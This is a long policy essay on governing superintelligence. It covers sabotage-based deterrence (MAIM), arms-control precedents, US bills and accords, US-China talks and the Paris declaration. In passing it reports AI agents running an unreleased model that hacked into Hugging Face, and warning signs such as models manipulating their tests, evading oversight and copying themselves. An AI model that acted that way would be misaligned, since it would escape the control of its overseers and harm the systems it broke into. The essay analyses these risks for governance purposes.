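Tan thinks this protection disappears in a race to build artificial general intelligence, because the first state to build an obedient system would dominate so completely that nobody could retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, instead expects nuclear states to keep their ability to retaliate, since they could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect computers from networks.

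The threat of retaliation offers no protection against an uncontrolled system, because it deters people who are choosing whether to attack, and nobody chooses to lose control. A threat could help only if it came earlier, while a government was still deciding whether to build the system.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a threat of that kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplied data for training AI. Under their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the plan with an argument that runs roughly like this:

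1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could crush its rivals, and they could not rely on its promises not to.
2. A state that lost control of one would endanger them too.
3. So its rivals have good reason to stop the project before it finishes, however it would have ended.
4. They are able to. The data centres are enormous and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
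5. A government that expects sabotage will not make the attempt.

Unusually in this debate, the argument holds whether or not a superintelligence would obey its owner. It also does not depend on anyone caring about humanity as a whole, since each state acts only for its own survival and everyone else benefits from the restraint.

MAIM is partly a forecast. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* presents it as a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival and use force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default. MAIM is also a proposal to make this less chaotic. States would say in advance what they would not tolerate and would respond in steps, each warning the rival that the next was coming. They would begin with covert interference in a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically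 attack data centres only as a last resort.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and would leave people with very little oversight of what the systems were building.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises the plan's two companion policies. Non-proliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities from spreading uncontrolled, partly because terrorists could use them. Competitiveness means ensuring that other countries don't reach superintelligence first. Competitiveness fits awkwardly with deterrence, because a rival may be unable to tell whether a state is keeping up or trying to pull ahead.

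### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than the deterrence plan allows for. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that deterrence requires a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent superintelligence. He thinks recursive self-improvement could reach superintelligence within days or weeks.

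Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. If those projections are wrong, states could agree on an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety, but they would have to do so before they knew they needed it.

It might also be hard to tell when a recursion had begun, because AI systems can take over research gradually. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it could conclude only that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information.

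Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a company that automates one more part of its research may not realise that it has crossed a foreign government's line, whereas someone who attacks a power grid knows they are doing so.

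### Would sabotage prevent a race or start a war?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known response to MAIM in 2025. They argued that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

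We can test this objection with the earlier game with two builders, in which building alone is worth 14 to a state at a 5% risk of losing control. Suppose sabotage stops the project with probability *s* and, when it does, costs the builder *c* in wasted money and damage. Building is then worth 14(1 − *s*) − *cs*. If *c* is zero, building is still worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed, as the RAND researchers say. But if sabotage works 90% of the time, a loss of only 1.6 is enough to deter the state. If it works half the time, the loss has to be 14. MAIM therefore depends heavily on reliable sabotage, so the large number of targets is the more serious objection.

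Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, possibly without attacking hundreds of sites. They add that threats would help even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what it intended.

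The RAND team also feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. Their point is fair, since Katzke and Futerman found a similar danger of war without assuming that anyone had adopted MAIM. Making sabotage official policy could still add to the danger, because a government that found foreign malware in its data centres would have to guess whether it was a warning or the start of a war. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that limited attacks are harder to deter than large ones and can escalate into them.

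*Against racing to AGI* supports deterrence but argues that it could become more dangerous if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, because the only threat left would be missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. Mueller notes that keeping American AI vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would not be easy, because the industry is so large and mostly privately owned. Its companies also need better security against theft. A company could perhaps guard its model's weights closely while leaving its power supply exposed, but its investors might not like that.

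Mazarr argues that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM is a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and liken MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would hold for some years, until states had an arrangement that was easier to verify.

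Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep up with each other and make their societies harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so no single moment would let one country take everything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States prioritise avoiding disaster over winning the AI race or slowing it down.

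If change is gradual, these plans look safer than MAIM. They would help much less against an uncontrolled superintelligence that could overpower any state, because better-protected power grids would probably not stop it. A promise not to attack AI projects would also rule out one way of stopping a reckless builder.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the states that had the bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the states without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them. Governments declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the records with what they find. They aim to notice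 within about a month if eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing.

The consultants of 1946 thought inspectors could not cope if governments ran their own nuclear plants. The results have been better than they feared but far from perfect. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the following decade, and by 2025 only nine did. Inspections helped, but so did pressure and protection from the superpowers. India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Iraq came close to building a bomb while it was a member, because inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared and the important work was elsewhere.

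Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that many governments let inspectors into their nuclear plants because a plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspectors could show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

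OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison works best for physical equipment, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of very expensive factories, and inspectors can count them. The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to copy, because it let some states keep nuclear weapons that the rest gave up. Every state could accept the same ban on superintelligence, but a freeze at today's level would preserve the American and Chinese lead, and other countries might reasonably ask for something in return.

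Vaynman and Volpe call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed, at least for the large general models on which other AI products depend. To tell whether a model was for civilian or military use, inspectors would need access to its algorithms and training data, which could expose military and commercial secrets far outside the agreement's scope.

This is a strong objection to a treaty on military AI, but part of it does not apply to superintelligence. An uncontrolled system built for cancer research would be as dangerous as one built for war, so inspectors would not need to know its purpose. They could check how capable it was, or how much computing power went into it, and leave ordinary AI alone. But they would still have to enter buildings that hold secrets.

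Vaynman and Volpe suggest two alternatives. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This might calm an arms race but would not stop anyone losing control of a civilian system. In *Dual Use Deception*, they suggest controlling what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late to contain an uncontrolled superintelligence.

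They also studied 24 weapons technologies and found that arms control almost always failed when military and civilian versions looked alike and both were in wide use. Cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology were all in this "dead zone". In the 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The only agreement in the dead zone covered biotechnology, and it had no inspections.

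### One ban with inspectors and one without

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gave nobody the job of checking whether they complied. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, joined it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. American officials were suspicious, but Moscow did not admit to its biological weapons programme until 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Sverdlovsk shows that a state may continue a dangerous project even after an accident has killed its own citizens, so the fear of losing control of superintelligence may not be enough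 by itself to restrain governments.

Negotiators later spent six years drafting a system of checks for biological weapons. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a permanent body of inspectors. They watched the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023, and they visit civilian chemical plants. Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemical industry pressed for limits on these visits to protect its trade secrets. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but inspections did not stop it from later using sarin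 and chlorine on its own people.

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones, partly because an army needs them by the tonne. A biological weapon can start from a small tube of bacteria, which a laboratory can destroy before inspectors arrive and regrow after they leave. A frontier AI system resembles chemical weapons during training, because developers need a large, visible industrial site. Once trained, it is more like the tube of bacteria, because somebody can copy its weights onto a few disks. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence therefore have good reason to focus on training.

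### Why arms control is so rare

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would often be better off agreeing to spend less. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states fail to agree because the inspections needed to catch cheating would also reveal other information to a rival. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting it inspect anything it liked, but if the inspections reveal too much, the rival may do better by using the information to attack.

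In a simplified version of their model, a state keeps an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds before anyone can react, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. G is what the state gains from success, k is the cost of the programme, and S is what the state loses if the agreement ends. Suppose λ is 0.2, k is 2 and S is 10. Inspectors then need at least a 50% chance of catching the programme if G is 40, and at least a 75% chance if G is 50. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 60% chance would reveal enough secrets to invite an attack. An agreement is then possible if G is 40 but not if G is 50.

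If inspections revealed cheating at once and nothing else, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. The other side could respond just as it would have done without an agreement. This holds in the full model because S and G are linked. Aschenbrenner's warning that a few months' lead could be decisive is therefore a reason for much better inspection, but it does not show that a treaty is impossible.

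Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. It had reason to, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam personally, so proving that he had no weapons would have meant showing his enemies how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

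Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but did not limit armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed its military weakness, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem when they negotiated over medium-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty had narrower checks. At one Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some proposed checks on AI chips follow the same idea.

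The arms races in these three periods account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not the share of failed agreements that this problem explains. Some governments simply want the weapons. Political change may also matter. Uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements between rivals possible, according to a New Books Network summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*.

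Coe and Vaynman identify three things that help: a neutral inspector, better ways of observing from outside, and open societies. The United States is more open than China, so China would probably have to reveal more that was not already known. A neutral inspector could limit its reports to whether a state was complying, but both governments would have to trust it to keep everything else secret, and Iraq's experience would not encourage that trust.

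In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would then not have needed to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but the economic cost would have been huge. A ban on superintelligence for every purpose would likewise spare inspectors from having to tell civilian projects from military ones. Whether it would cost as much depends on how many of the benefits weaker AI could provide.

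Their theory also raises a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will push states towards inspections, and threats may well get governments to negotiate. But an inspector who learns where a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it, so a state whose rival has just threatened sabotage has a good reason to keep that inspector out.

The table compares how nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI would affect an inspector's job.

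| | Nuclear | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Plants and kilograms of uranium or plutonium | Very little, because agents regrow from tiny samples | Chips and large data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Who holds it? | Governments and closely regulated power companies | Governments, universities and companies | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian uses | Few, mainly electricity and medicine | Many, in medicine, farming and industry | Many, throughout the economy |
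| Does a failure harm the owner? | An accident can, but a guarded bomb does nothing until someone uses it | Yes, as at Sverdlovsk | Yes, if a superintelligence escapes control; an obedient one mainly threatens others |
| How late can cheating come to light? | Within weeks at a declared plant, but possibly years at a secret one | Many years later | During construction of a large data centre, but possibly only after training if the work is hidden |

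## National laws and agreements among a few states

Weapons inspectors can work only where governments let them in. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global scheme to control AI. While he is in office, the remaining options are national laws and any agreements the United States can reach with a few other countries.

Trump's main reasons for rejecting AI regulation were economic growth and winning the race. He said he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution", but conceded that "we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

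Growth and winning are reasons not to slow AI down at all, so they count against a strict American law as much as against a treaty. He also compared warnings about AI with those about global warming. Kovac points out that this comparison rests on a false account of climate science, and it has no bearing on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Xinhua reported that on the same day UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said that the leading countries must share what they learn about new dangers.

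### The White House accord

A week after the speech, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord deals with the frontier models that companies are already building. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the government's later announcement lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

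1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

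None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves room for later laws, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". The vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

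On 3 December, the White House published the accord's first deadlines, which the companies had agreed with its AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

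The accord covers training as well as release, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running a model that OpenAI never meant to release. An outside auditor might well have noticed that OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on that test. But the companies write their own standards, and if an auditor warned that a model was dangerous and the company's board carried on anyway, the accord would give nobody the power to stop it. Auditors may also miss dangers, and METR's reviewers acknowledged that their own methods could do so.

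Two weeks before the signing, a group of campaign organisations had told the Senate that voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set standards. A company that takes its promises seriously pays for the safety work and loses time, while a competitor can make the same promises and do less. A law would at least put both under the same obligation.

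### Could the government stop a dangerous project?

Members of Congress have proposed several such laws. For superintelligence, the important question is whether a government could use them to stop a dangerous project. Blocking the sale of a model is not enough if the model can escape during training or testing.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the libertarian magazine Reason describes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

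| Proposal | What the government could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A model that it finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The release of any advanced model that it has not approved | A model can do harm before its developer applies for release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | A release, or in an emergency work already under way; it could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start only after 18 months |
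| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | All work on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, with a pause on advanced AI | The listed traits may cover AI that people already use |

Apart from the ban, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally, whereas the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations to do the checking. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit growth in a model's capabilities or in the resources that go into it, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, the step that both Amodei and the proponents of sabotage worry about most.

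The delay before the SAFE AI Act takes effect is a serious problem. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of its new session in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, well after the date by which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but would have to know about the danger before most of the new testing had begun.

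A power to stop a project is also useful only if someone is willing to use it. The Commerce Secretary serves a president, and a president who thinks that whoever gets superintelligence first wins might not want to halt an American company over an ambiguous test. A ban leaves less to an official's judgement, but Congress has to define in advance what it bans. Including every possible precursor could outlaw useful products, while a ban on only finished superintelligence would apply too late. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

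No bill was close to becoming law in December 2026. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on the bills then under discussion, including Sanders's ban. Of the three newer proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any of them would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

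### Reaching a project abroad

Even the strictest American law could not give inspectors access to a Chinese data centre, but a national government has some influence over foreign developers.

A state or bloc can close its market to those that break its rules. The European Union applies its AI Act to any company that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based. This works well against a business that needs foreign customers. It would do little about a government that wanted superintelligence for military power, or a company that kept its best model for its own research, because neither would be trying to sell the dangerous system. The AI Act also exempts AI built only for military use or only for scientific research.

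Export controls reach further because they affect what a developer can build. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make some of the machines that chip factories need, tightened their own export rules. A country with a ninth of another's chips would take 18 months to finish a training run that took the other two months, unless better algorithms reduced the computing required.

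Some chips get past export controls. In December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion, Hashim and colleagues report. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones despite the controls. Export controls therefore seem able to delay a foreign project, but they cannot be relied on to prevent one.

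The United States has also loosened its export controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that his government would license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision, arguing that strict controls make sense mainly if superintelligence is near. Otherwise, it argues, they may not work, and they cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

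The conditional part of that argument is reasonable, but its factual part is now doubtful. It relied on evidence that AI progress had levelled off, and METR's November review of automated AI research suggests it has not. By Brookings's own reasoning, the case for controls is now stronger. But controls also have a drawback for safety, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, the United States will lose both the means of slowing Chinese projects and something it could have offered in return for inspections.

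A country can also set an example. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used ozone-destroying gases, nine years before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited those gases everywhere. In 1986 the American industry's lobby group supported international limits. Companies that already face rules at home have good reason to want their foreign competitors to face them too. American AI companies under a strict federal law might press for a treaty for the same reason.

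The more dangerous a rival thinks superintelligence is, the more another state's restraint can persuade it to hold back too. In the earlier payoff example, a state that puts the risk of losing control at 30% could change its choice after seeing real restraint, but one that puts it at 5% would treat the same restraint as an opportunity.

### Must domestic rules come first?

The argument for starting with national law is that treaties work through it. A government that promises others that nobody on its territory will build a superintelligence can keep that promise only if its officials have the legal power to enter private data centres, demand records and order a company to stop. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress did not pass the law needed to carry it out until the following year. A country that already had licences, trained inspectors and a register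 of large data centres could join an AI agreement much faster.

This shows that an effective treaty needs domestic law, but not that the law must take full effect first. Congress could create the inspectorate now and write limits that apply only once China adopts equivalent ones. Testing and reporting rules are worth having whatever China does, but the value of a long halt depends heavily on whether others halt too.

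The objection to acting alone is that rules in one country may only move the work elsewhere. Suppose a law removes a share *e* of the risk from the projects that stay, a share *m* of the work goes abroad, and work abroad is *k* times as dangerous as the unregulated work was at home. For small risks, the total risk compared with before is roughly

(1 − m)(1 − e) + mk,

so the law reduces the total as long as *m* is below e / (e + k − 1). If the law halves the risk at home and foreign projects are twice as dangerous, it helps unless more than a third of the work leaves. If foreign projects are only 1.2 times as dangerous, it helps unless about 71% leaves.

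The work would be hard to move because it depends on enormous data centres and on chips that the government can refuse to let out of the country. A foreign rival is more likely to take the lead than an American company is to move abroad. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect that race too little to matter, and that it is unclear which side they would help. This seems right for ordinary rules. If testing and reporting used 2% of American companies' computing power, a ninefold advantage over China would fall to about 8.8-fold. But the argument does not apply to a ban or a long pause, which would have to slow American developers substantially to achieve its purpose.

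Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the worldwide stage of Amodei's plan is by far the hardest, but that the earlier stages may not work without it, because neither the U.S. nor China will keep restraining its developers while it believes the other is secretly advancing. That is a good reason for the U.S. to begin talking to China before it finishes its own legislation.

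### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between two governments is easier to reach than one among 190, and the developers nearest to superintelligence are mostly in the United States and China. Trump objected to global control but still sought an agreement with China. The weekend before his UN speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was discussing a channel for AI incidents with Chinese officials, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xi Jinping then came to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September both governments announced what the leaders had agreed.

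A White House fact sheet gives the US account, and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese one. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports what Trump and the Chinese government said about that meeting, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) gives Bessent's account.

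| | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name (September) | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | Calls it AI and does not mention a new name |
| Dialogue (September) | To discuss "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November | To exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Incidents (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
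| Shenzhen (November) | "Joint guardrails", without details; humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

The September accounts agree closely apart from the name, and they are equally vague. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Since the US government now uses "SI" for all AI, the wording could cover anything from a fraud carried out with a chatbot to an escaped model. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, and that analysts thought these modest steps worthwhile although the summit produced no breakthrough.

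An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese firm instead of Hugging Face. China might have taken this for an American attack, and a prompt explanation from the US government could have stopped it from retaliating. But the explanation might have come late, because OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The channel therefore depends on companies noticing their failures and reporting them, which domestic law can require.

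The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen talks differed. The American commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions would limit what armies delegate to machines. Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a company could lose control of a superintelligence during civilian research even if armies delegated nothing to it. China's phrase about human control covers that case, but it is a statement of principle, and neither side has announced a limit on what its developers may build. Voice of America reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

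Talks like these can still help two governments that both fear losing control. But a government that thinks the danger is small would need better evidence or the threat of penalties, and a channel for reporting accidents provides neither.

### The Paris declaration

Other governments tried a broader agreement on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris with about 50 participants, many of whom joined by video. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The declaration stayed open to others, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

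Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed Macron's Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord and Microsoft had not, so a company's decision to sign seems to depend on more than its willingness to promise safety.

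The signatories describe the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and say that no single country, company or international organisation can manage them all. They promise a common framework for evaluating models, a public store of test results, and warnings to one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Loss of control is one of the risks they name.

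But for binding standards they rely on "competent national authorities", which for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft mainly means the US government, which did not sign and prefers self-policing. The companies' promise to comply strictly with national standards adds little until Congress or the states set some. Sierra Leone's government can regulate the use of AI within its borders, but it has no authority over the laboratories whose failure would endanger its people.

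CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The governments had trouble agreeing even on the wording. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The shared tests could still be useful because other governments could repeat them.

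### A pact that does not need trust

Wagman's proposal is stricter and narrower than the Paris promises. It requires the United States and China to agree only that certain outcomes would be catastrophic for both, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission, evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors. She does not expect the two countries to trust each other, or to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI.

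She would not have them negotiate a permanent speed limit. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as:

- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- a sharp improvement in dangerous biological or hacking skills
- an unusual jump in the use of computing power
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing.

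If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheaters to face a high enough chance of being caught, and serious enough consequences if they are, that each side is better off complying.

Wagman used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards in that field. The task force has no police or treaty of its own. Its members review one another's laws and publish lists of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. Many governments have changed their laws to get off the lists, but North Korea has stayed on one for years. A country that expected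 superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage might likewise accept serious financial harm.

Timing would be difficult too. Suppose a warning sign appears six months before the dangerous capability, evaluators report every three months, and the two governments then argue for two months about whether anyone has crossed the line. They might have as little as one month left to stop. The pause would therefore have to begin almost automatically, in response to signs that neither side could easily dispute.

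American developers would probably reach the warning signs first, because they are ahead. They would have to pause while Chinese developers caught up, at which point China would have to stop too. The pact could therefore use up the American lead and leave the two countries level. Supporters of racing would find this unacceptable, but it is a much smaller loss than falling behind. A government that sees a serious risk of losing control should be willing to accept that loss, provided it can detect Chinese cheating in time.

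A pact between two countries would also need a plan for everyone else, because other developers would probably catch up eventually. The two countries could delay this by restricting chips, guarding their models against theft and closing their markets to developers who ignored the warning signs. Other countries might reasonably ask why they should obey limits they had no part in setting.

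## Treaties and bodies meant to bind every state

Countries outside a pact between the United States and China might more readily accept limits set by a body they belonged to. Governments and researchers have proposed four main kinds of body, with very different powers.

| | What it decides | How it checks | How it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | What the evidence shows about the danger | Reads research and whatever companies and governments disclose | It has no means of enforcement |
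| Inspectorate with common standards | Whether developers meet agreed safety rules | Tests models, audits companies and visits sites | Reports violations, which states then punish |
| Prohibition | How far anyone may develop AI | Counts chips, monitors their use and keeps track of researchers | Trade restrictions and sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Joint project with a monopoly | How and when to build superintelligence, and whom it should obey | Puts members' staff inside the project and monitors large training runs elsewhere | Withholds chips, profits and access to its models |

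By December 2026 only a scientific panel existed.

### The scientific panel and the Security Council

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess the evidence without telling governments what to do, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. As world leaders gathered in New York in September 2026, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre.

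A panel can help when governments disagree about the risk. A government that underestimates the danger may distrust a warning from its rival, but it should find the same warning more convincing from scientists of many countries. No state can silence the panel by refusing to take part. But the panel would probably know nothing about a secret project, and governments may agree about the evidence and still not restrain themselves. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the climate panel published its first report in 1990.

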